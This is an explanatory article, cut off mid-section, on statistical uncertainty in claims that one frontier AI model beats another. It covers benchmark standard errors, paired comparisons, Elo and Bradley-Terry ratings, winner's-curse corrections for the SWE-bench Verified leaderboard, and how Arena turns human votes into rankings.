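# Statistical uncertainty in claims that one frontier AI model surpasses another

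## What it takes to show that one model is better than another

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now release them within weeks of each other, usually claiming that the new model beats a named rival or leads a table. The evidence is nearly always a number: a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), a composite index that combines scores from several benchmarks, or a rating based on human votes between pairs of answers. Each of these numbers has some error, and when two models are close together, the error can be larger than the gap between them. The statistical methods for judging whether a gap is real are old, and much of the work behind them comes from school testing and chess.

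Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on its composite Intelligence Index, one point ahead of Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A day earlier, the firm had announced that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was "overtaking" Carbon (60) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59) (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Artificial Analysis does not always describe one-point gaps this way. On a separate coding index, Neon scored 59 and two Anthropic models scored 58, and the firm called these results "in line". It also reported that Neon's 59 was three points above Carbon's 55, which is possible only if it rounded both scores. A reported lead of one point could therefore be a gap of anywhere from almost zero to almost two points.

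### What a lead asserts

At its narrowest, a higher score can mean that one model does better on these exact tasks. Few people care about that for its own sake, since nobody needs those tasks solved again. A more useful claim is that the model would also do better on further tasks of the same kind, such as bugs in other programs or other physics problems. The broadest claim is that the model is better at a whole field, such as science, or at everything.

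Launch announcements tend to base broad claims on narrow evidence. OpenAI reported new highs for Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests scientific research tasks, and on the Vals Science Index. It also said it believed Astra was the best model in the world for scientists, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Eight days earlier, Anthropic had written in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". Each company can cite a benchmark in its favor, since Artificial Analysis found Astra ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science and Fable 5.2 ahead on CritPt v2, a test of reasoning in physics. Which model is better "in the sciences" depends on which tasks count as science and how much weight each gets, and neither result can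 settle that.

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) distinguishes scoring from measuring. Suppose one model scores 86% and another 84% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. These scores don't show what ability the test captures, whether it is one ability or several, or whether the models would rank in the same order on different questions.

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) checked the last of these for MMLU in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. They had 15 models' answers to 100 questions in each subject, with each question asked in 100 different wordings. They compared the models several times, changing only what they counted as one observation. The average gap between any two models stayed the same each time.

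When Neuhof and Benjamini treated each of the 570,000 answers per model as an observation, every model had a clear rank of its own, but they point out that this supports conclusions only about that particular test set. When they counted each subject as one observation, the error reflected how much the gap between two models varies across subjects. The ranks became less certain, and any of three models could have held fourth place. The ranks were clear again when they counted each prompt wording as one observation, even after they cut the wordings to 57 to match the number of subjects. The choice of subjects therefore mattered more than the phrasing of the prompt. Within virology alone, almost no model was distinguishable from any other. A clear lead on a test can therefore be weak evidence that the model would also lead on a new subject.

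### Where the error comes from

**Choice of tasks.** A benchmark contains only a few hundred or a few thousand of the tasks its makers could have written, and one model may score higher just because that selection suits it. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of work by its researcher Evan Miller, opens with this concern. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random draw from an infinite pool of possible questions. People actually choose benchmark questions by hand, but generalizing from these tasks to others requires some assumption of this kind. Under this assumption, the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

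Related questions provide less evidence about a model's ability than the same number of independent ones. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems, each asked in several languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this using real model data, the standard error on MGSM nearly doubled. On DROP, where many questions are about the same reading passage, it tripled.

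**Variation between runs.** A language model normally picks each next piece of text at random, from probabilities it computes, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, from the machine-learning conference ICLR, lists other sources of variation: hardware that does not behave identically each time, randomness in the environments where AI agents act, and the evaluation procedure itself.

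Miller puts the choice of tasks and the variation between runs into one formula:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) ÷ number of questions

Running each question K times divides the within-question part of the variance by K and doesn't change the rest. In his example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the remainder comes from the choice of questions and only more questions will reduce it. For the narrow claim about these exact tasks, that remainder doesn't count, so repeated runs alone can be enough. A tester also can't count ten answers to each of 500 questions as 5,000 independent questions.

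**Systematic error from the test setup.** The test setup is everything around the model: agent software, tools, prompt, reasoning effort, and limits on time and computing. A setup that favors one model does so on every run, so adding tasks doesn't remove the bias, and error bars don't include it.

Independent testers of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in Anthropic's Fable line, partly scored a different model, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes. Anthropic's safety classifiers screened each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and a flagged prompt got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A fallback model also affects one of OpenAI's launch comparisons. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that Astra led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, but noted that Fable's results exclude nine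 tasks on which a fallback model was used. The two models' scores therefore cover slightly different sets of tasks.

A model's effort setting can change which model comes out ahead. On the GDP.pdf benchmark, Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" effort setting and 28.0% at the higher "xhigh" setting, while Carbon scored 28.4%. Depending on the setting, Neon is five points ahead of Carbon or just behind it, though chance may account for part of the difference between Neon's two scores. Neon's one-point lead on the Intelligence Index also depends on the setting, because it compares Neon at xhigh with Carbon at high. Artificial Analysis reports that Neon at high effort only matches Carbon, but at less than half the cost, which may well matter more to a customer.

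### 74% against 72%

In a hypothetical test, models A and B answer the same 500 questions once each. A gets 370 right (74%) and B gets 360 (72%).

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the estimate and the value it estimates, when the distance comes from chance in what was sampled. For answers that are either right or wrong, with p the share of right answers and n the number of questions, it is

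standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

which gives about 2.0 points for each model. A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. The name means that the method behind it produces a range that covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. For A the range is about 70 to 78, for B about 68 to 76.

What matters, though, is the error of the difference. If the two scores were unrelated, as when each company tests its own model on its own random selection of questions, the squares of the two standard errors would add up:

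√(2.0² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.8 points

The lead of 2 points then has a confidence interval from −3.5 to +7.5, which is close to no information about who is ahead.

But A and B answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the two models question by question. Suppose the results fall out like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
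|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 340 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 20 | 110 |

On 450 of the 500 questions the models do equally well or equally badly, and those questions favor neither. All of the evidence about who is better sits in the 50 disagreements, 6% of the questions in A's favor and 4% in B's. Score each question as +1, −1 or 0, and the standard error of the average is

√((0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02²) ÷ 500) ≈ 1.4 points

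That is half the unpaired figure, and it requires no extra testing. The interval is now −0.8 to +4.8, which still contains zero, so the lead remains unproven. For comparison, 50 tosses of a fair coin produce a split of 30 to 20 or more uneven about one time in five.

Unproven does not mean equal. The best single guess is still that A leads by two points, and A could be almost five points better. The test was just too small to say. If the models went on disagreeing at the same rate, about 960 questions would bring a two-point lead to the edge of significance at the 95% level. That is less comforting than it sounds, because if the true lead is two points, the observed lead will land below two about half the time, and half of all such tests would miss it. For an 80% chance of detecting the lead, Miller's sample-size formula gives

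(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0996 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,950 questions

where 0.0996 is the variance of the question-by-question differences. With 500 questions the chance is a little under 30%. Without pairing, the requirement would be about 7,700.

To do the paired calculation, an outsider needs the results for each question, or at least the correlation between the two models' scores (about 0.75 in the example). A reader with only the two percentages has to use the unpaired figure of 2.8. Miller therefore asks companies to publish paired differences and correlations.

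His rule of thumb is that a new benchmark should have at least 1,000 questions, because he calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969. That calculation contains an error. With the correlation of 0.5 that he assumes, the variance of the differences is 1/12, not 1/9, which lowers the number of questions to about 730. The advice is still reasonable, because real benchmarks rarely fit the example's simple assumptions and many leads are smaller than three points.

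These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. They can fail badly when there are few observations. For example, a model that solves 30 out of 30 tasks gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that it is certain to solve every similar task. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the usual error bars for benchmarks with thousands of examples but argue against them for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred, which now include many specialized tests.

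The software company Vellum, in its review of Anthropic's results for the earlier Fable 5.1, gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science. OpenAI claimed a 9-point gain for Astra over its own previous model on the same benchmark. If OpenAI's runs had standard errors of similar size, then at best the unpaired interval around that gain would extend almost 10 points either way and narrowly include zero, though a paired comparison might well exclude it.

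Counting wins across benchmarks doesn't help either. In a hypothetical example from Miller, Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three tests, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and loses the third by 2.5. Only the loss is statistically significant. The test Dreadnought lost has 5,000 questions, while the one it won by 3.1 points has 164.

Very large tests have the opposite problem, because a lead of a tenth of a point can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest fixing in advance a margin below which two models count as equivalent, for instance two points, and testing whether the lead exceeds it. With that margin, A's observed lead of exactly two points would not show that A is better, however large the test.

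### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Some comparisons have no answer key. A person sees two answers, picks the better one, and the ranking has to come out of many such votes. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, θ, and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θA − θB)))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that passes through 50% when the strengths are equal and flattens toward 0 and 100%. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the predicted win rates, so the zero point is arbitrary. The odds that A beats B are exp(θA − θB), and odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. This is a strong assumption because it rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and human preferences may contain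 such cycles.

The Elo scale, from the chess rating system of Arpad Elo, expresses the same strengths in friendlier units, with 400 points standing for odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB) ÷ 400))

Here RA and RB are the ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%. Neon leads one category of the AA-Briefcase test with 1771 Elo, against 1726 for the previous leader. If Artificial Analysis uses the usual scale, graders would prefer Neon's work to the previous leader's about 56% of the time.

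"Elo" is also the name of a procedure, and this causes some confusion. In chess, ratings change after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the probability from the formula above, and K sets the step size. Truong and Koyejo describe this as essentially a Bradley-Terry model with running updates. The running updates make the order of games matter. Say A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1,016 and B falls to 984. B's win then counts as a mild upset, moves both ratings by 17.5 points, and leaves B about 3 points ahead. In the other order A ends up ahead.

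A single fit uses the whole record at once to find the strengths that make that record most probable. Every vote counts equally no matter when it was cast, so A and B come out level with one win each. The fit also yields standard errors. Game-by-game updating makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, but the single fit is the natural choice for a model whose internals stay fixed. A leaderboard can still report the results on the Elo scale.

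### Test items as opponents

Designers of school and psychological tests arrived at nearly the same formula from another direction. Item response theory is a family of models that estimate a test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. In the two-parameter version, the chance that a test-taker with ability θ solves an item of difficulty β is

P(solves the item) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (θ − β)))

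The second parameter, a, is the item's discrimination, or the steepness of the curve. A model half a unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time when a is 2 but only 56% of the time when a is 0.5, so the steeper item separates strong models from weak ones much better.

When a = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the question's difficulty, β, in place of the opponent's strength. Test theorists call this special case the Rasch model. Mathematically, attempting a question is equivalent to playing a match against it. If models A and B attempt the same question, the odds that only A solves it, rather than only B, are exp(θA − θB), regardless of the question's difficulty.

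If each of the 50 questions on which A and B disagreed counts as a match, A won 30 and B won 20. Those odds of 1.5 to one correspond to a lead of about 70 Elo points, with a 95% interval from roughly −28 to +169. This is the same lead as the two percentage points on the same 500 questions, though it sounds more impressive in Elo points. The interval still contains zero.

The cancellation depends on every item having the same discrimination. Truong and Koyejo stress that the number of correct answers holds all the information about ability only in that case. When discrimination varies, a correct answer on a more discriminating item should count for more, and two models with the same percentage can get different ability estimates. Difficulty also affects precision, because an item provides the most information about a model that has an even chance of solving it, and less than a fifth as much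 about one that solves it 95% of the time. A benchmark on which the leading models all score in the high nineties is therefore poor for ranking them, even if it has thousands of questions.

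## SWE-bench Verified: how much of a record score is luck

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real bug report or change request that the project's developers have since resolved. An AI agent gets the text of the request and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the request. The grader runs tests that the agent never saw. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and the rest check that nothing else broke. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

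OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) introduced the benchmark as a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, a larger collection from 2023. For about eighteen months it was the standard coding score at model launches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then announced that the company had stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. The best results have since passed 95%, so the benchmark is now little help in telling which current model is better. It is still useful for studying luck because its public leaderboard comes with a record of which tasks each entry solved.

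### Why the highest score is too high

A single score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of many scores is more likely to be too high, because good luck with the choice of tasks helps a model finish first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions for oil leases, where the winning bidder tends to be the company that most overestimated the amount of oil.

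The effect is easiest to calculate when all the competitors are equally good, so that every difference between their scores is luck. With two scores, a and b, the higher one is

max(a, b) = (a + b) ÷ 2 + |a − b| ÷ 2

The first term is correct on average. In the second, the difference a − b has a standard error √2 times that of one score if the errors are independent. The average size of an error on a bell curve is about 0.8 standard errors, so the second term averages √2 × 0.8 ÷ 2, or about 0.56 standard errors of one score. When two models are equally good, the higher score is therefore too high by more than half a standard error on average.

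If ten systems are equally good, each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors above its true value. The chance that this holds for all ten is 0.933 to the tenth power, or almost exactly half. The best of the ten scores therefore exceeds its true value by more than 1.5 standard errors half the time, and its average excess is 1.54 standard errors. The average grows slowly with the number of systems, to 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. On 500 tasks, a score near 79% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of ten equal systems would score about 2.8 points too high on average.

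That figure assumes unrelated errors, but leaderboard entries attempt the same tasks, and only the luck that they don't share can decide the winner. If any two scores have correlation ρ, the result for ten equals becomes

expected overstatement = √(1 − ρ) × 1.54 × standard error

At a correlation of 0.75, as in the earlier example of models A and B, the overstatement halves to 1.4 points. The lowest-ranked system's score is too low by the same amount, so ten equal systems would spread over 2.8 points and look like an ordinary leaderboard.

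The winner's curse is smaller when one model is clearly better. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated pairs of models on 500 tasks. When the true success rates were 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average, and the worse model won 43% of the time. When the rates were 50% and 60%, the winner's score was less than 0.01 points too high on average.

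### Resampling fewer tasks than the benchmark has

Nobody knows the true success rates on a real leaderboard, or which entries are tied, so Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement from the task-by-task results with a version of the bootstrap. A bootstrap repeatedly draws a random sample of the benchmark's tasks, allowing repeats, and recomputes the result for each sample. The existing tasks stand in for the wider pool of possible tasks, and the variation between samples shows how much the result could change by chance.

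The ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, underestimates how much luck adds to the winning score when models are equally good. Suppose one of two such models scored a point higher by luck. The bootstrap treats the observed scores as the true ones, so the lucky model has an expected one-point advantage in every draw. The simulated models are therefore less evenly matched than the real ones, and luck adds less to the winning score. A larger benchmark doesn't fix this, because the accidental gap and the noise in the draws shrink at the same rate.

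Drawing fewer tasks does help. The accidental gap stays the same size while the noise in each draw gets larger, so the simulated race comes closer to a tie again. The answer then has to be scaled back down to the size of the full benchmark. For two tied models, a draw of m tasks from N recovers on average this share of the true overstatement:

1 ÷ √(1 + m/N)

The ordinary bootstrap, with m equal to N, recovers 71%, whether the benchmark has a hundred tasks or a million. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, rounded down, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. That should recover 81%, and in their simulated near-tie the correction removed 82%.

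The procedure for SWE-bench Verified goes like this:

1. Arrange the results in a grid with a row for each of the 500 tasks and a column for each of the 173 entries.
2. Draw 268 rows at random, with repeats. Drawing whole rows keeps every entry on the same tasks and so preserves the correlation between scores.
3. Score and rank all the entries on the drawn tasks.
4. For each position in the ranking, take the entry that landed there and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
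5. Repeat 5,000 times, average the differences for each position, and multiply by √(268 ÷ 500), about 0.73.

The result is the number of points to subtract from the score at that position. It estimates how much luck is normally needed to finish there, so it doesn't show whether this particular leader was lucky.

The same 5,000 draws also give rank probabilities, the shares of draws in which an entry held each position. Removing the top 10% and bottom 10% of an entry's ranks leaves an 80% rank interval, the range of positions it could plausibly hold. Xu and colleagues use these intervals to group the entries into tiers. They go down the leaderboard from the top, adding entries to a tier as long as at least one position lies inside the intervals of all its entries, and start a new tier when no such position is left.

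Drawing 268 tasks is a compromise. The proof behind the method requires the share of tasks drawn to shrink toward zero as the benchmark grows, and 268 is more than half of 500. But much smaller draws would hide real differences in noise. In the simulated race between 50% and 60%, drawing only 41 tasks produced a correction of 0.8 points when almost none was needed. For Verified, smaller draws would raise the first-place correction from 1.1 points to as much as 1.9, so the published estimate is on the cautious side.

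### The leaderboard of February 2026

Xu and colleagues took the leaderboard as it stood on 27 February 2026. These were the top seven of its 173 entries:

| Place | Agent software and model | Score (%) | Corrected (%) | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE, Claude Opus 4.5 (medium effort) | 79.2 | 78.3 | 1–6 |
| 1–2 | Sonar, Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 1–6 |
| 3 | TRAE, Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 78.2 | 1–7 |
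| 4 | live-SWE, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 76.7 | 2–13 |
| 5–7 | Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 76.2 | 3–15 |
| 5–7 | EPAM AI/Run, Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 3–15 |
| 5–7 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 (high effort) | 76.8 | 76.2 | 3–16 |

The correction is 1.12 points for first place and smaller for second. Since the two leaders are tied, each gets the average of the two corrections, 0.90 points, or four to five tasks out of 500. After correction, their lead over the third entry drops from 0.4 points to 0.1.

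The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry in 26.4%. The other 170 entries shared the remaining 14%. These figures estimate how often each system would top the table if the same entries faced a fresh set of similar tasks. They are not the probability that each system is the best, because a system that is best by a small margin could still finish first only a third of the time.

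Thirteen entries share the top tier, and sixth is the rank that all of them could plausibly hold. The tier is based on 80% intervals, which are lenient. It grows to 24 entries with 95% intervals and to 29 with 99%. Some of the 13 are probably better than others, but 500 tasks are too few to determine their order.

During 2025 the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times. The median increase was 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Increases that small are very weak evidence of a better system. The seven weren't necessarily all luck, though, because the earlier records were inflated too, and part of the error cancels when one record is compared with another.

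Xu and colleagues advise developers who claim a record to lead by more than the estimated inflation. That test alone is too easy to pass. The two leaders are 2.4 points ahead of the entries in fifth to seventh place, well over twice the estimated inflation, yet all seven are in the same tier. Progress over longer periods is easier to establish. According to OpenAI, the best reported score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. That six-point gain is about 2.3 standard errors even without pairing, though the winner's curse affects both scores.

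### One model in three of the top seven places

Claude Opus 4.5 appears three times in the top seven, twice at 79.2% and once at 76.8%. The lowest-scoring entry is the one with the high effort setting. The 2.4-point spread must come from something other than the model, such as agent software, effort setting or chance. EPAM's entry also scored 76.8% with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The table therefore ranks combinations of a model and its agent software, and some entries, such as Atlassian's, don't name the model.

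Comparing two models requires running both with the same agent software. With the live-SWE agent, Opus 4.5 scored 1.8 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro. If the paired standard error was about 1.4 points, as in the earlier example, even that gap is too small to rule out luck.

SWE-bench's developers keep a separate "Bash Only" table in which every model works through mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop with access to a command line. Xu and colleagues analyzed 41 models from this table. The leader's score fell from 76.8% to 75.7% after correction, it held first place in 41.6% of the draws, and six models shared the top tier. There was no clear winner even when every model used the same simple agent. The developers also warn that results from versions 1 and 2 of the agent may not be comparable.

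The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark independently. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores rose significantly when it retested key models in February 2026 with upgraded agent software, test environment and token limits. Companies have also used different sets of tasks, usually because some tasks wouldn't run reliably. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI leaves out 16 for the same reason. It found that this would change one model's score by only 0.1 percentage points, although omitting 16 tasks could change a score by up to 3.2.

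### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested their method by splitting benchmarks in half. They ranked the models on one half of the tasks, calculated the correction from that half alone, and compared the results with the same models' scores on the other half. They did this 200 times for each of 14 benchmarks. On average across the benchmarks, the winner's score differed from its score on the other half by 2.38 points before the correction and by 0.73 after it. Halving a benchmark makes the winner's curse about 1.4 times as large, so the uncorrected error on the full benchmarks should be smaller.

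The correction worked less well below first place, where it cut the average error by about half. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the winner's error from 1.96 points to 0.18, but it turned second place's overstatement of 0.66 points into a slightly larger understatement of 0.72.

A further check used 100 artificial leaderboards that resembled Verified but had known true success rates. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this bias to 0.21 points, and the ordinary bootstrap reduced it to 0.46. These reductions of 85% and 68% are close to the 81% and 71% that the formula gives for two tied models. The correction reduced the typical error of the winner's score much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because it doesn't remove the ordinary noise of a 500-task test.

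### Other benchmarks, and the price of precision

Across the 14 benchmarks, the first-place correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven. The largest was for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, a general test of language models. That part has only 50 tasks, and 19 of the 81 models shared its top tier. The smallest was for WildBench, which has 988 prompts based on real users' requests. Even there, two models shared the top tier, so a small correction doesn't guarantee a clear winner. Only two benchmarks had a leader in a tier of its own. One was the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, where the leader scored 98.25%.

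Like the standard error, the inflation halves when the number of tasks quadruples. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like Verified would need about 630 tasks to reduce first-place inflation to one point, about 2,500 for half a point, and 63,000 for a tenth of a point. These figures assume that the new tasks resemble the old ones and that the competitors stay the same. If a larger benchmark attracts more entries close to the top, the inflation will be larger than these estimates.

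### What the correction leaves out

The calculation treats each entry's results as fixed, although they would vary if the same agent were run again. The order at the top is therefore even less certain than the rank intervals suggest.

The main analysis also treats the 500 tasks as independent, although they come from only 12 projects and tasks from the same project are probably related. When Xu and colleagues allowed for correlation within each project, the first-place correction hardly changed, at 1.16 points. But the third entry now came first most often, in 33.8% of the draws against 30.6% and 29.1% for the two leaders, and the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. They call this a stress test, since 12 projects are too few for a reliable estimate. The smaller tier may also partly reflect the method, because this version uses the noise of a full 500-task benchmark and the main one uses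 the larger noise of 268 tasks. Either way, the number 13 depends on assumptions that are hard to check with this data.

When the leader is clearly better, the method can subtract too much, as it did by almost 0.2 points in the simulated comparison of a 50% model with a 60% model. It also can't correct for biases unrelated to which tasks were drawn. Teams may adjust their systems after seeing their results, or publish only the best of several private variants. Models may also have seen the answers.

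There is good evidence that frontier models have memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and for some tasks each could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a function with the exact name `get_annotation`. Others checked for changes that belonged to a different bug report.

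The flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, and OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer. Yet a table from R&D World (2026), based on Anthropic's documents, lists scores of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. A score of 95.5% leaves only 22 or 23 tasks unsolved, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least about 60 of the flawed ones. It may have memorized details of the original fixes or guessed well what the hidden tests required. The audit may also have been too harsh. Resampling can't distinguish between these explanations, because a memorized task counts as solved in every draw.

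OpenAI suggested SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but withdrew the recommendation after five months, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Launch announcements have begun to drop SWE-bench Verified. The main comparison table in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), for a coding model released in November, covers five other tests. On two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Gemini 4 Neon by 0.6 and 1.1 points, margins the same size as those behind the old SWE-bench Verified records.

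Benchmarks made of newer tasks reduce the risk of memorization but are often smaller. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tested seven models on 100 new programming tasks, with five runs per model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both were at least 17 points ahead of the third model. Other things being equal, the winner's curse is about 2.2 times as large on a benchmark with a fifth as many tasks as Verified.

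## The Arena ranking: turning human votes into an order

Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models from these votes, without fixed tasks or an answer key. Researchers, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It has since become a company, called first LMArena and now Arena. On 22 November 2026, its main text leaderboard ranked 427 models from 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520.

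In the voting process that *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes, a user types any prompt and sees two answers side by side. The user can keep chatting before choosing an answer, "tie" or "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Knowing the brand might sway voters, so Arena also discards conversations in which users try to get a model to identify itself. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, these are less than 4% of all votes. Another filter limits how often the same prompt can count, and removes about 10%.

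Chiang and colleagues chose each pair of models on the site with a probability proportional to how much one more vote on that pair would reduce the error, which favors pairs with few votes so far. In a simulation based on real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between models to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. For the overall scores, it reduced the number of votes needed by only about 5%.

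### From votes to scores

All the scores come from a single Bradley-Terry fit to the whole record of votes. Each vote adds this amount to a total:

w × [y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the voter prefers model A, given the two models' scores. The result y is 1 for a vote for A, 0 for a vote for B and ½ for a tie, and w is a weight. The fitted scores are the ones that maximize the total. If A has a 90% chance of winning, the part in brackets is −0.1 when A wins and −2.3 when A loses. Upsets therefore affect the scores much more than expected results do.

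The weight is larger for pairs of models that have met less often, so that the scores approximate those that would result if every pair met equally often. This matters because a model may do better against some rivals than its score predicts, and then its score depends on which opponents it faced. If the Bradley-Terry model described voters perfectly, the weighting would make no difference on average, because a model would earn the same score against any set of opponents. LMArena introduced an improved version of the weights in July 2025 and warned that it would widen the confidence intervals, since a few votes on a rare pair can now have a large effect on the scores.

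Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so the fit also needs a fixed reference point. Arena set an older open model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114 points, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025). If that is still the reference, a score of 1,526 means only that a model is 412 points above Mixtral and would beat it at odds of about 11 to one.

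Counting a tie as half a win for each side is simple, but the fitted model then never predicts a tie. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried two older extensions of Bradley-Terry that predict ties and make them more likely between closely matched models. The extensions misjudged tie rates by more than 10% when they used a single setting for how often voters declare a tie, but fit much better when that setting could vary from pair to pair.

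Arena also publishes a version of the leaderboard without ties. Its vote counts for the top models are about a quarter lower because it drops their ties. Each tie pulls the average result toward one half, so leaving ties out widens the gaps between models' scores. Carbon's lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 19 points with ties and 24 without, so leads from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The intervals widen by a similar proportion, so the evidence that Carbon is ahead is about equally strong in both.

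### Adjusting for style

Voters tend to favor long answers with headings and bullet points, regardless of content. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, asked why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. It found that the ranking changed when it adjusted for length and formatting.

The adjustment adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

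log odds that A beats B = (θA − θB) + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in formatting)

The fit estimates the β values and the strengths θ from the same votes. If voters generally prefer the longer answer, β₁ accounts for that preference, so a model's θ does not rise because of wins due to length alone.

The adjustment can change the order near the top. In an earlier copy of Arena's unadjusted leaderboard, Opus 5.5 was second, 15 points ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder, which was seventh. In the adjusted leaderboard of 18 November, Muse Wonder was third, 4 points ahead of Opus 5.5. Some of that change may come from new votes, because Muse Wonder had twice as many by then.

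Whether the adjusted order is better depends on why long answers win. A longer answer may be padded or more complete, and the votes alone can't separate the two. When Arena built a similar adjustment for the emotional tone of answers, it cautioned that positive tone might correlate with real quality. The effect of style also differs between uses, which is why LMArena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025.

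### How precise a score is

Until July 2025, Arena calculated its intervals with a bootstrap of the votes. It then switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gave almost the same intervals with much less computing. Chiang and colleagues had already tested a formula of this kind, known as the sandwich estimator:

variance of the scores = H⁻¹ × V × H⁻¹ ÷ number of votes

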